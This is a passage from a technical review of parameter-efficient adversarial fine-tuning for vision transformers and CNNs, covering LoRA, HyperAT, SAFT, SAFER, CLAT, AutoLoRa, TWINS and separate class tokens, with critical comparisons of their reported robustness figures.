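The comparison with other small updates is lopsided, because the LoRA and FullLoRA baselines used only standard adversarial training, while HyperAT also had DKL. The appendix gives a fairer comparison, with plain LoRA trained separately on each loss. These are AutoAttack accuracies for ViT-B on CIFAR-10:

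| Training method | Full fine-tuning | Plain LoRA | LoRA generated by HyperAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.55 | 47.25 | 49.15 |
| MART | 47.15 | 47.18 | 49.49 |
| TRADES | 48.09 | 49.07 | 49.85 |
| DKL | 49.21 | 50.40 | 50.21 |

Plain LoRA with DKL beats full fine-tuning by more than a point and HyperAT by a tenth of a point, and it scores about the same as HyperAT+. It trains about half as many parameters as HyperAT, which trains 18.26 million. Most of HyperAT's advantage on this dataset therefore comes from the DKL loss. HyperAT's trials with different combinations of methods support this. In those trials, every combination with DKL scored between 50.04% and 50.38%, and every combination without it scored between 48.21% and 49.67%. Standard training plus DKL did slightly better than all four methods together.

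The hypernetwork still improved the LoRAs for the other three losses by 0.8 to 2.3 points, probably because they shared what the network had learned from DKL. Merging also gave a better balance between clean and robust accuracy, with HyperAT+ reaching 85.96% clean accuracy, compared with 83.45% for plain LoRA with DKL. Averaging four separately trained LoRAs gave the highest clean accuracy, 88.76%, but only 46.70% under AutoAttack. HyperAT's results leveled off as rank increased, much as FullLoRA's did, going from 49.58% at rank 8 to 50.51% at rank 32 and 50.45% at rank 64.

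On the larger ViT-L, full fine-tuning with DKL was slightly more robust than HyperAT+ (51.13% against 51.04%), but HyperAT+ had considerably higher clean accuracy (88.99% against 84.02%).

HyperAT+ had its largest lead on Imagenette, with 65.89% under AutoAttack compared with 62.50% for full fine-tuning with DKL. Those figures may come from a small sample. Lv and colleagues describe a test set of 3,925 images, but no whole number of correct answers out of 3,925 gives either the 66.41% or the 71.09% they report for PGD. Both match whole numbers of correct answers out of 256. If they tested on only a few hundred images, a lead of three points could be due to chance.

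Plain LoRA's lead over full fine-tuning is also hard to reproduce. Yuan and colleagues found that LoRA was three points behind full fine-tuning with MART, the same gap as with standard training. In the 2026 re-run, LoRA trailed by 3.4 points with TRADES and 6.7 with MART, though the learning rate probably put it at a disadvantage. Lv and colleagues may have got better results because they left some backbone weights trainable. In the journal version, *Hyper adversarial tuning for boosting adversarial robustness of pretrained large vision transformers* (2026), Lv, Fan and colleagues still describe HyperAT as a new state of the art.

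### LoFT and sharpness-aware LoRA

Fu, Fang and colleagues (2024) report the highest early figure for LoRA on CIFAR-10 in *LoFT*, where they adversarially trained it on a backbone pretrained without labels. The abstract gives 83.38% clean and 58.44% robust accuracy with 1 to 5% of the parameters. It does not name the attack or the budget, so the robust figure can't be compared directly with the AutoAttack results above. The baseline, at 77.41% and 45.04%, is a different kind of method that uses adversarial examples during pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show whether LoRA would match full adversarial fine-tuning of the same backbone.

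*SAFER* (Gopal, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports still higher numbers. It uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss before computing each update. This favours weights around which the loss stays low. SAFER applies the method only to the roughly 5% of layers where the adversarial loss has the largest gradient, and reselects them every ten epochs.

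With LoRA on a ViT-B, SAFER raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 from 60.70% to 70.20%, at a budget just below 8/255. Gopal and colleagues did not report AutoAttack for the LoRA models, and their other results make the PGD figures doubtful. Without LoRA, SAFER's ViT-B had 71.95% robust accuracy under PGD-20 but 53.51% under AutoAttack, a drop of 18 points, compared with four for the same network with standard adversarial training. Gopal and colleagues rule out gradient masking because attacks transferred from other networks did less damage than direct ones, but the gap still means that PGD missed many adversarial examples within the budget. If the LoRA model has a similar gap, its accuracy under AutoAttack is in the low fifties.

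## Updating a small subset of the original weights

A trainer can also update a few of the network's existing weights and freeze the rest. This leaves the network's layers and speed unchanged. Each chosen weight can move independently, so the change doesn't have to be low-rank, unlike in LoRA. The difficulty is choosing which weights to train.

### How SAFT chooses weights

Wang and colleagues propose sparse adversarial fine-tuning (SAFT) in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*. It works in three steps:

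1. Train the non-robust backbone adversarially for one epoch, and record the size of each weight's gradient throughout.
2. Select the 5% of weights with the largest average gradient.
3. Train adversarially for 40 epochs, updating only the selected weights.

The score of a weight $\theta_i$ is

$$s_i = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\big|\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\big|\Big],$$

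where $\delta$ is the perturbation that the training attack finds. The search covers only the attention and feed-forward matrices. In a ViT-B, 5% of these would be about 4.2 million weights, but Wang and colleagues report 3.1 million, or 3.6% of the network.

Because the score averages absolute values, it measures the average size of a weight's gradient, not how far the weight moves. If one weight's gradient alternates between +0.4 and −0.4 while another's stays at 0.1, the first has the higher score even though its updates cancel out.

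The set of weights with the largest gradients also changes during training. By the tenth epoch, SAFT's original selection included only 56% of the weights in the top 5%. Wang and colleagues kept the original selection and did not test updating it.

### Evidence that the selected weights matter

In a ViT-B trained on CIFAR-10, the top 5% of weights accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient size. The share was similar on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, but only 43% in a ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues don't give a comparable figure for ordinary training, so this concentration may have little to do with robustness.

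They next took a fully fine-tuned ViT-B and set some of its weights to zero:

| Weights set to zero | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.04 | 43.60 |
| Random 5% | 81.83 | 39.48 |
| 5% with the largest adversarial gradients | 29.82 | 3.70 |

Clean accuracy collapsed too, so classification in general depends on these weights. Wang and colleagues point out that robust accuracy fell by a larger proportion. But this also happened when they zeroed the 5% of weights with the largest values in a SAFT-trained network, where clean accuracy fell by 24% and robust accuracy by 58%. Robust accuracy may be more sensitive to any damage. A better test would reset the selected weights to their pretrained values, which would undo only what adversarial training had changed.

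Training different selections of the same size gives stronger evidence:

| The 5% of weights trained | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.32 | 11.92 |
| Largest values | 38.32 | 22.18 |
| Largest gradients on clean images | 54.33 | 25.36 |
| Largest gradients on attacked images (SAFT) | 82.55 | 44.41 |

However, all four runs used the same training schedule, which favours SAFT. With a small learning rate $\eta$, the first step lowers the loss by about

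$$\eta\sum_{i\in S} g_i^2,$$

where $S$ is the set of trained weights and $g_i$ is the gradient of weight $i$. SAFT's selection should hold at least two-thirds of the sum over all weights, because large gradients count for even more once squared. A random selection holds about 5%, so it starts at least 13 times more slowly.

The random selection may therefore have needed a higher learning rate. Yuan and colleagues reached 23.58% robust accuracy under PGD-20 by training only the normalisation layers of a ViT-B, at a learning rate of 1. That is twice the accuracy of the random selection, with about one-eightieth as many trainable parameters. The two experiments started from different pretrained weights, but the choice of weights alone does not easily explain the difference.

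The selection of weights depends little on the attack used to compute the gradients. When Wang and colleagues used PGD-20, PGD-100, CW and AutoAttack, any two selections had 83% to 92% of their weights in common.

### SAFT compared with full fine-tuning

The table gives accuracy in percent at a budget of 8/255:

| Network and dataset | Clean, full | Clean, SAFT | AutoAttack, full | AutoAttack, SAFT |
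|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 85.04 | 82.55 | 41.16 | 41.61 |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 83.09 | 78.13 | 40.53 | 38.47 |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 72.00 | 67.37 | 35.92 | 33.20 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 64.14 | 62.60 | 22.58 | 21.80 |
| ViT-B, TinyImageNet | 58.82 | 54.40 | 14.92 | 14.34 |

Wang and colleagues describe SAFT as approaching or surpassing full adversarial fine-tuning. Under AutoAttack, SAFT does better only in the first row, by 45 images out of 10,000, which could easily be chance. Its clean accuracy is lower in every row. When they used the MART loss instead of standard adversarial training, full fine-tuning reached 44.73% under AutoAttack and SAFT reached 40.50%.

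Still, SAFT comes close while updating very few weights. Updating only 1% of them gave ViT-B 40.82% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, less than one percentage point below the result with 5%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that SAFT can beat full fine-tuning because it overfits less to the attacked training images. Their results on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set with the same classes as CIFAR-10, fit this explanation. Robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 28.20% for SAFT, 27.10% for LoRA and 25.05% for full fine-tuning, although full fine-tuning had the highest clean accuracy.

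Wang and colleagues' full fine-tuning baseline also looks weak. Even the plain LoRA model of Yuan and colleagues, with 45.13% accuracy under AutoAttack for ViT-B on CIFAR-10, was more robust than both that baseline and the SAFT model. Both groups trained for 40 epochs on 32 by 32 images, but their backbones differed, with clean accuracies of 98.65% and 96.26% before adversarial training.

### Does low rank explain LoRA's shortfall?

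Wang and colleagues found that LoRA's accuracy under AutoAttack was three points lower than SAFT's on CIFAR-10 and more than nine points lower on TinyImageNet, where it was only 4.89%. They conclude that LoRA cannot represent the changes needed for robustness because those changes are sparse rather than low-rank.

But Wang and colleagues may have used too low a learning rate for LoRA. They describe no search for a better one, so they probably did not tune the LoRA baseline. LoRA did not collapse on TinyImageNet when Yuan and colleagues used a much higher rate and images 224 pixels wide instead of 64. Their LoRA model had 83% of the robust accuracy of full fine-tuning, compared with 33% for Wang and colleagues' model.

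A large scaling factor could have made up for the low learning rate. LoRA software usually multiplies $BA$ by $\alpha/r$, where the user sets $\alpha$, and the loss reduction from the first step grows with the square of this factor. With a factor of 1, LoRA's first step at rank 32 reduces the loss by about 1/72 as much as full fine-tuning does at the same learning rate (see the previous section). Matching full fine-tuning would take a factor of $\sqrt{72}\approx 8.5$, or $\alpha\approx 272$. Users normally set $\alpha$ to one or two times the rank, which is 32 or 64 here. Wang and colleagues do not report their $\alpha$.

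An untuned learning rate can badly distort such comparisons, as research on language models shows. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), many variants beat plain LoRA at low learning rates because LoRA's gradients are small. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the variant LoRA-GA scored 64.06% on school mathematics problems, compared with 52.82% for plain LoRA. With better-chosen rates, plain LoRA outperformed most of the variants.

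*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compared LoRA with nine variants and found that their best results were within 1 to 2% of each other once each method had its own learning rate. The paper also surveyed 64 papers on LoRA methods and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. None of its experiments involved adversarial training, where the methods could differ more.

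The learning rate is therefore a more likely cause of the collapse on TinyImageNet than low rank. Low rank could still explain a smaller gap, since LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 3 to 8 points in Yuan and colleagues' experiments even at the higher learning rate.

### DoRA under adversarial training

Wang and colleagues also base their conclusion on DoRA, a variant of LoRA that treats each vector in a weight matrix as a length and a direction:

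$$W' = m\,\frac{W+BA}{\lVert W+BA\rVert}.$$

The norm applies to each vector separately, and $m$ contains one trainable length per vector. On CIFAR-10 with ViT-B, DoRA reached 40.29% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 38.63% for LoRA and 41.61% for SAFT. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between DoRA and SAFT to the low-rank update that DoRA still applies to the directions.

DoRA's total change to a matrix need not be low-rank, because it can change the lengths of all the rows or columns. Its advantage over LoRA could come from this extra freedom, or from faster training at a learning rate too low for LoRA, since the lengths receive useful gradients from the first step.

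Gopal and colleagues, who developed the sharpness-aware method SAFER, also found a small advantage for DoRA. With standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, DoRA's accuracy under PGD-20 was 0.8 points higher than LoRA's on ViT-B and 2.6 points higher on DeiT-Ti, a much smaller vision transformer. Changing the optimiser made a far bigger difference. On DeiT-Ti, switching from stochastic gradient descent to sharpness-aware minimisation raised LoRA's robust accuracy from 40.23% to 51.45% and its clean accuracy from 57.01% to 71.45%.

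Their LoRA results relative to full fine-tuning are also inconsistent. With stochastic gradient descent, LoRA's accuracy under PGD-20 was eight points lower than full fine-tuning's on DeiT-Ti but eight points higher on ViT-B. With baselines this unstable, a gap of two or three points between LoRA and another method is weak evidence of which is better.

### What a fair test needs

To compare full fine-tuning, LoRA, DoRA and SAFT fairly, researchers would search for the best learning rate for each method separately, and for LoRA's $\alpha$ as well. The search range should be wide enough that the best value doesn't lie at its edge. Researchers would choose the settings with the highest robust accuracy on images held out from training, then report AutoAttack results from several runs on the same backbone.

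Training LoRA at rank 768 would isolate the effect of rank, because $BA$ could then represent any change to ViT-B's attention and feed-forward matrices. If LoRA still failed on TinyImageNet, low rank could not be the cause. This test would require retuning the learning rate at each rank, because the estimate of 1/72 for the first step rises to 1/3 at rank 768.

Another test, which needs no further training, would be to replace the change that full adversarial fine-tuning made to each matrix with the closest rank-32 matrix and measure robust accuracy again. If most of the robustness remained, a rank-32 solution would exist and LoRA's difficulty would be finding it. A loss of robustness would be harder to interpret, because training might still find a different low-rank solution.

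### Selecting whole layers

The simplest way to choose layers is to pick one kind in advance, but this works poorly. On Imagenette, Yuan and colleagues measured 27.6% accuracy under AutoAttack after training only the normalisation layers of a ViT-B and 24.8% after training only the patch embedding, compared with 67.6% after full fine-tuning. Both choices also did badly on CIFAR-10.

Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT*, instead look for the layers that amplify an attack most. They define the weakness of the features $F_i$ after layer $i$ as the average change that an attack causes in them:

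$$W_\epsilon(F_i) = \frac{1}{N_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sup_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\lVert F_i(x+\delta)-F_i(x)\rVert_2\Big],$$

where $N_i$ is the number of features. A layer's criticality is the weakness after it divided by the weakness before it. If an attack changes the features by 0.2 before a layer and by 0.6 after it, the layer's criticality is 3. CLAT trains about 5% of the layers, those with the highest criticality, to classify clean images correctly and to keep their features stable under attack. It reselects the layers every ten epochs.

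CLAT normally follows 50 or more epochs of adversarial training on the whole network, so it refines a model that is already robust. On a ResNet-50 and CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.22% to 49.45%. CLAT did much worse when Gopal and colleagues applied it to networks pretrained without adversarial training. The ResNet-50 reached 35.67% robust accuracy, compared with 56.35% under PGD for full adversarial training. Across six convolutional networks, the shortfall was between 15 and 29 points.

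Reselecting the layers was essential. With a fixed selection, the ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD fell to 54.22%, lower than before CLAT. SAFT does well with a fixed selection, perhaps because its selected weights are spread over many layers.

CLAT doesn't carry over well to vision transformers. On an adversarially trained ViT-S, it lowered accuracy under PGD-20 from 50.86% to 46.12%. Gopal and colleagues explain that the criticality ratio is unreliable for transformers because the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers are not directly comparable. RiFT, from *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, aims to improve generalisation by fine-tuning a part of an adversarially trained network that matters little for robustness. It also lowered the ViT-S's robust accuracy, to 45.93%.

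SAFER therefore ranks layers by the size of their gradient under attack, much as SAFT ranks individual weights. On ViT-S, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.37% to 50.12%. Randomly chosen layers gave 46.19%, so the selection accounts for about four points. Under PGD-20, random layers still gave 64.35%, so the large gap between SAFER's PGD and AutoAttack results does not depend on which layers are chosen.

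SAFER also normally starts after the whole network has been adversarially trained. When Gopal and colleagues instead trained a DeiT-Ti with SAFER from the beginning, the model eventually reached accuracy competitive with standard adversarial training but took much longer. Because SAFER reselects its layers every ten epochs, far more than 5% of the network may have changed by the end of training.

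## Separate branches for clean and adversarial images

Adversarial training often includes a loss on clean images to protect clean accuracy, but clean and adversarial images can push the same weights in different directions. Several methods try to reduce this conflict by using some separate parameters for each kind of image. Most of them still train the whole main network, so they are not parameter-efficient.

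### Measuring gradient conflict

Let $g_c$ and $g_a$ be the gradients of the clean and adversarial losses with respect to the shared weights. The usual measure of conflict is their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(g_c,g_a)=\frac{g_c\cdot g_a}{\lVert g_c\rVert\,\lVert g_a\rVert}.$$

If the cosine similarity between the clean and adversarial gradients is negative, a small step that follows only one of them raises the other loss. A step that follows their sum can still lower both. For example, if both gradients have length 1 and their similarity is −0.4, each loss falls by 60% as much as it would from following its own gradient alone. But if the adversarial gradient were three times as long, the clean loss would rise, because 1 − 3 × 0.4 is negative.

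In *AutoLoRa*, Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2024) measured this similarity during full adversarial fine-tuning with TRADES. It stayed between about −0.55 and −0.3 on a dataset of textures, and between about −0.5 and −0.2 on CIFAR-10. They argue that the conflict makes training unstable and limits robustness.

Some conflict is unavoidable, however. When training on a sum of two losses converges, the total gradient is zero, so the two average gradients cancel and their similarity is −1. Xu and colleagues averaged the similarity over individual images, and that average need not reach −1, but a negative value may mean only that training has found a compromise between the two losses.

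Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, also take the lengths of the gradients into account:

$$\mu=\lVert g_c\rVert\,\lVert g_a\rVert\,\big(1-\cos(g_c,g_a)\big).$$

At a budget of zero, the attacked image is the clean image, so $\mu$ is zero. Xue and colleagues prove an upper bound on $\mu$ that grows with the square of the budget. They also trained a linear classifier to distinguish two handwritten digits, a case where the worst attack has an exact formula. As the budget rose, $\mu$ grew almost quadratically, and both clean and robust accuracy fell. But a larger budget by itself makes the task harder, so this doesn't show that the conflict caused the loss of accuracy.

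The experiments of Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, are more informative. They penalised differences between a network's internal features for clean and attacked images, and measured how far this penalty conflicted with the classification loss. One remedy was to stop the penalty from pulling clean features towards attacked ones. The other was to use separate batch normalisation layers, which rescale features by their mean and spread over the current batch of images. The results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

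| Change | Gradient similarity | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 82.93 | 46.50 |
| One-way penalty | 0.68 | 82.47 | 45.21 |
| Separate normalisation | 0.14 | 84.35 | 47.96 |
| Both | 0.59 | 85.51 | 49.30 |

On its own, the one-way penalty removed most of the gradient conflict but slightly lowered robust accuracy. It helped only when combined with separate normalisation. Higher gradient similarity is therefore not enough to show that a method improves robustness.

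### How AutoLoRa separates the objectives

AutoLoRa sends attacked images through the main feature extractor, with weights $\theta$, and clean images through the same extractor with a low-rank correction $BA$ added. Its loss is

$$\lambda_1 L_{CE}\big(f_{\bar\theta+BA}(x),y\big)+(1-\lambda_1)L_{CE}\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)+\lambda_2 L_{KL}\big(f_\theta(x'),f_{\bar\theta+BA}(x)\big),$$

where $x'$ is the attacked image. The bar over $\theta$ means that training treats these weights as constants, so the clean loss updates $A$ and $B$ but not the extractor. The last term makes the branch a teacher. It trains the extractor to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the branch gives the clean one. The separation isn't complete, because both paths share the final linear classifier.

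The loss weights depend on the branch's clean accuracy on the training set, $s$, after each epoch:

$$\lambda_1=1-s,\qquad \lambda_2=6s.$$

If the branch classifies 30% of the clean images correctly, the three terms have weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 1.8. At 90%, the weights are 0.1, 0.9 and 5.4, so training starts mainly with clean images and moves on to the harder adversarial objective.

AutoLoRa also sets the learning rate automatically. The rate starts at 0.01, and every few epochs AutoLoRa checks robust accuracy on a held-out 5% of the training images. If progress has stalled, it halves the rate and returns to the best weights so far.

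After training, the user discards the branch and classifies every image with $\theta$ alone, so the finished network is as fast as the original. At the default rank of 8, the branch adds 4.87% to the number of parameters. AutoLoRa therefore trains slightly more parameters than full adversarial fine-tuning, whereas LoRA is normally used to train fewer.

### AutoLoRa's results

Xu and colleagues mostly used networks that were already robust, having been adversarially pretrained on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255. They compared AutoLoRa with full fine-tuning using TRADES and with TWINS, an earlier method that uses two sets of normalisation statistics. The results below are for a ResNet-18 at 8/255, averaged over three runs:

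| Dataset | Clean, full | Clean, TWINS | Clean, AutoLoRa | AutoAttack, full | AutoAttack, TWINS | AutoAttack, AutoLoRa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.51 | 85.27 | 84.20 | 47.52 | 47.89 | 48.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.55 | 63.03 | 62.10 | 24.07 | 25.45 | 27.48 |
| Textures | 47.86 | 49.07 | 48.72 | 20.37 | 20.87 | 21.91 |
| Dogs | 47.23 | 48.73 | 48.57 | 8.14 | 9.35 | 10.75 |
| Birds | 47.88 | 51.62 | 51.00 | 15.66 | 15.95 | 16.62 |
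| Caltech-256 | 61.85 | 65.22 | 64.16 | 38.17 | 38.23 | 39.00 |

AutoLoRa was the most robust method on all six datasets, beating TWINS by 0.7 to 2 points, though its clean accuracy was slightly lower. With a ResNet-50, its lead over TWINS under AutoAttack ranged from 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 to 3 points on dogs. With a ViT-B on CIFAR-10, it beat full fine-tuning by only 0.7 points under ten-step PGD (54.10% vs. 53.39%).

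AutoLoRa is also less sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning and TWINS. On CIFAR-100, Xu and colleagues switched off the automatic learning rate and tried initial rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.03. AutoLoRa's accuracy under AutoAttack stayed between 27.21% and 27.51%, while full fine-tuning ranged from 18.29% to 24.07%. TWINS reached 25.45% at best and fell to 1% at the highest rate. The automatic learning rate is therefore convenient, but it does not explain AutoLoRa's advantage on this dataset.

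The branch's contribution is harder to isolate because AutoLoRa also adds a classification loss on attacked images, which the TRADES baseline lacks, and changes the loss weights during training. Xu and colleagues did not test the same loss and schedule without the branch. They report that AutoLoRa raises gradient similarity on CIFAR-10 to between about 0.5 and 0.75. But this compares the gradients of two losses that both push the prediction on an attacked image towards the right answer, so the gradients would be expected to be similar.

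AutoLoRa did worst when the backbone was non-robust. The next table shows its ResNet-18 results for different pretraining budgets, where 0 means ordinary pretraining. The test attack was ten-step PGD at 8/255.

| Pretraining budget | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD | Textures, clean | Textures, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.36 | 27.21 | 26.54 | 9.63 |
| 1/255 | 59.37 | 29.97 | 46.22 | 24.41 |
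| 4/255 | 62.10 | 32.71 | 48.72 | 27.34 |
| 8/255 | 62.82 | 33.31 | 47.76 | 27.63 |

On textures, AutoLoRa lost about two-thirds of its robust accuracy when it used a non-robust backbone, even though the whole network was trainable. It still beat full fine-tuning (7.23%) and TWINS (8.72%) in that setting, so the backbone mattered far more than the choice among these methods.

### TWINS and its two sets of statistics

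*TWINS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is a fine-tuning method meant to preserve the robustness of an adversarially pretrained network. It uses two branches with shared weights. The Frozen Net normalises features with the means and standard deviations stored during pretraining, while the Adaptive Net uses those of the current batch. In the basic version, each branch processes half of the attacked images, so the branches don't separate clean from adversarial images. Both losses update the shared weights, and only the Adaptive Net is used after training.

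With an adversarially pretrained ResNet-50, TWINS had higher clean accuracy than standard adversarial fine-tuning on all five datasets, but its effect on robustness was mixed:

| Dataset | Clean, standard | Clean, TWINS | AutoAttack, standard | AutoAttack, TWINS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.77 | 91.24 | 48.46 | 49.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.48 | 70.72 | 23.47 | 26.73 |
| Caltech-256 | 75.90 | 76.86 | 43.85 | 43.69 |
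| Birds | 65.74 | 68.09 | 22.82 | 22.33 |
| Dogs | 60.09 | 64.98 | 12.30 | 14.37 |

Part of the gain comes from faster training. With ordinary batch normalisation, doubling a weight vector leaves the layer's output unchanged and halves the gradient. Frozen statistics remove this effect, and Liu and colleagues measured larger gradients without a matching increase in noise. The pretrained values of these statistics also help, but they don't explain the whole improvement. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with means of 0 and standard deviations of 1, accuracy fell, though TWINS still beat standard training in clean or robust accuracy on some datasets.

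TWINS's advantage in robustness also nearly vanished when Xu and colleagues re-ran the ResNet-50 experiments. Liu and colleagues had found that adding TWINS to TRADES raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 on CIFAR-100. In the re-run, the gains were 0.06 and 0.11 points, mainly because the TRADES baseline did better.

### Separate class tokens

A vision transformer normally adds a trained vector called the class token to the sequence of image patches. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, trained one class token for clean images and another for attacked ones, with all other weights shared. This adds only 768 parameters to a ViT-B. They didn't start from a frozen backbone, though, but trained all 86 million parameters from scratch on ImageNet. The results are for a budget of 4/255:

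| Training images | Class token in use | Clean | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Single | 82.64 | 0 |
| Attacked | Single | 76.88 | 56.19 |
| Both | Single | 82.37 | 0 |
| Both | Clean | 83.56 | 0.01 |
| Both | Adversarial | 77.69 | 49.87 |

Swapping the class token, a single vector of 768 parameters, switches the network between almost no robustness and about 50% robust accuracy. The final classifier doesn't use the class token's output, so the token affects the prediction only by influencing the patches through attention, as a prompt token does. The swap has such a large effect because the shared weights learned both behaviours, so this result doesn't show that 768 parameters could make an ordinary frozen network robust.

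The fully shared network's 0% may be due to the weak training attack rather than a conflict between clean and adversarial images. Rebuffi and colleagues used only two PGD steps in training, and they describe the failure as catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the training attack but not stronger ones. Sharing all parameters does not always lead to this failure. Waseda and colleagues trained a fully shared ResNet-18 on clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images with ten-step PGD, and it reached 46.50% under AutoAttack.

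Reducing the weight of the clean loss from 0.5 to 0.4 raised accuracy with the adversarial token to 52.19% under PGD. Under AutoAttack combined with another strong attack, accuracy with this token was 49.55%, 4.6 points lower than after training on attacked images alone (54.15%). Training on both kinds of image raised clean accuracy with the same token by 1.4 points, to 78.25%.

Rebuffi and colleagues also mixed the two tokens into one:

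$$\phi=\beta\,\phi_{\text{clean}}+(1-\beta)\,\phi_{\text{adv}}.$$

As $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1, robust accuracy falls smoothly and clean accuracy rises, reaching 81.49% at an equal mix and 83.76% with the clean token alone. Averaging the class probabilities from two separate passes gave a better trade-off but doubled the computation. Mixing the weights of two independently trained networks failed, with an equal average reaching only 0.14% clean accuracy, close to random guessing among 1,000 classes.

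### Later methods

Whole networks can be averaged if their weights stay close during training, much as HyperAT can merge LoRA modules generated by one shared network. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) extends a 2023 method that trains one complete network on clean images and another on adversarial ones. A third network holds a running average of their weights, and both networks periodically restart from it. After training, the user keeps only the averaged network. The method separates the clean and adversarial objectives more fully than AutoLoRa does, but it trains twice as many weights as full adversarial fine-tuning.

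Other methods keep a single network and change the gradient. When the similarity between the clean and adversarial gradients is below a chosen threshold, Xue and colleagues add enough of the clean gradient to the adversarial one to reach that threshold. Otherwise they follow the clean gradient alone. They also tested this with adapters and report a better balance of clean and robust accuracy. This is the closest experiment here to a small update on a frozen backbone, but those backbones, too, had been adversarially pretrained.

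Their CIFAR-10 results need an independent check. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch had 74.42% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and 70.33% at 32/255, where accuracy should be far lower. AutoPGD, a stronger attack that is part of AutoAttack, reduced these figures to 63.01% and 44.55%, which are still surprisingly high. *ExGrad* (2026) continues this approach. It computes three gradients from the same weights, combines them according to how each affects the network's confidence margin, and subtracts the clean gradient.

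### When nobody knows which images are attacked

Separate parameters for clean and adversarial images are a problem if the finished system still needs them, because nothing indicates which set to use for a new image. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) raises this objection to networks with separate normalisation layers for the two kinds of image.

AutoLoRa avoids the problem by discarding the clean branch, and TWINS avoids it by keeping only the Adaptive Net. Waseda and colleagues use the layers trained on attacked images for every input. Generalist++ produces a single averaged network. With separate class tokens, the operator has to choose a token or a mixture in advance.

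The best choice of token depends on how common attacks are. In the table above, the clean token gets 5.87 more images right per hundred clean images, and the adversarial token gets 49.86 more right per hundred attacked images. The clean token therefore gives more correct answers if fewer than about one image in ten is attacked. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which is rarely true when an attacker chooses the images.

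A detector could choose the token for each image, but the attacker could then target the detector too. If an adversarial example fooled the detector, the network would process it in clean mode, where robust accuracy is 0.01%.

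## How non-robust features limit small updates

A non-robust backbone hurt even AutoLoRa, which trains the whole network. A method that freezes most of the backbone should depend more on the pretrained features. The dependence is strongest when only the classification head is trained.

### When two images collide

In an invented example, a cat image has just two pixel values, (100, 60), and a dog image has (140, 32). A frozen feature extractor outputs a single feature, the sum of the two values, which is 160 for the cat and 172 for the dog. A head that predicts "dog" when the sum is above 166 classifies both correctly.

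An attacker who may change each value by 3 units can turn the cat into (103, 63) and the dog into (137, 29). Both now sum to 166, so the head receives the same input for each, gives the same answer, and gets one of them wrong. No other head can do better, whatever its size or training. The original first pixel values differ by 40, so a classifier with access to them could withstand any change of less than 20 per value.

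Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, turn this argument into a lower bound on the loss of every possible head. For an extractor $f$ and two images $u$ and $v$ of different classes, the smallest budget that allows a collision is

$$\varepsilon^*_f(u,v)=\inf_{f(\tilde u)=f(\tilde v)}\max\big(d(u,\tilde u),\,d(v,\tilde v)\big),$$

where $\tilde u$ and $\tilde v$ are the altered images. In the example it is 3 with the extractor and 20 without.

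The bound for a whole dataset comes from linking every pair of images from different classes that can collide, meaning that perturbations within the budget can give both images the same features. If $q_u$ is the lowest probability that the attacker can force the head to give the correct class of $u$, every linked pair must satisfy $q_u+q_v\le 1$. The average cross-entropy loss on such a pair is therefore at least $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, which a head reaches by giving each of the two classes 50%. If 1,000 images contain 300 colliding pairs that share no images, every head makes at least 300 errors under attack. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, had already derived this kind of bound for classifiers that can use the raw pixels.

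A linear layer creates extra collisions only if it discards information. When the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change, the smallest budget that allows a collision is half the distance between the two images, measured only along the directions the layer keeps. A ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, also discards information. Bhagoji and colleagues give the example of the points (1, 4) and (9, −5). Without the ReLU, the points need a budget of 6.0 to meet halfway. With it, a budget of 5 is enough, because the points can move to (4, 0) and (4, −5), and the ReLU maps both to (4, 0).

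The bounds were computed for small networks on pairs of classes from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. Freezing just the first linear layer of a fully connected network raised the lowest achievable loss, and including the ReLU after that layer raised the loss further. Narrower layers raised it more. Features from adversarially trained networks usually allowed a lower loss than features from ordinary networks. Freezing a convolutional first layer did not raise the lowest achievable loss, because the layer had more outputs than inputs.

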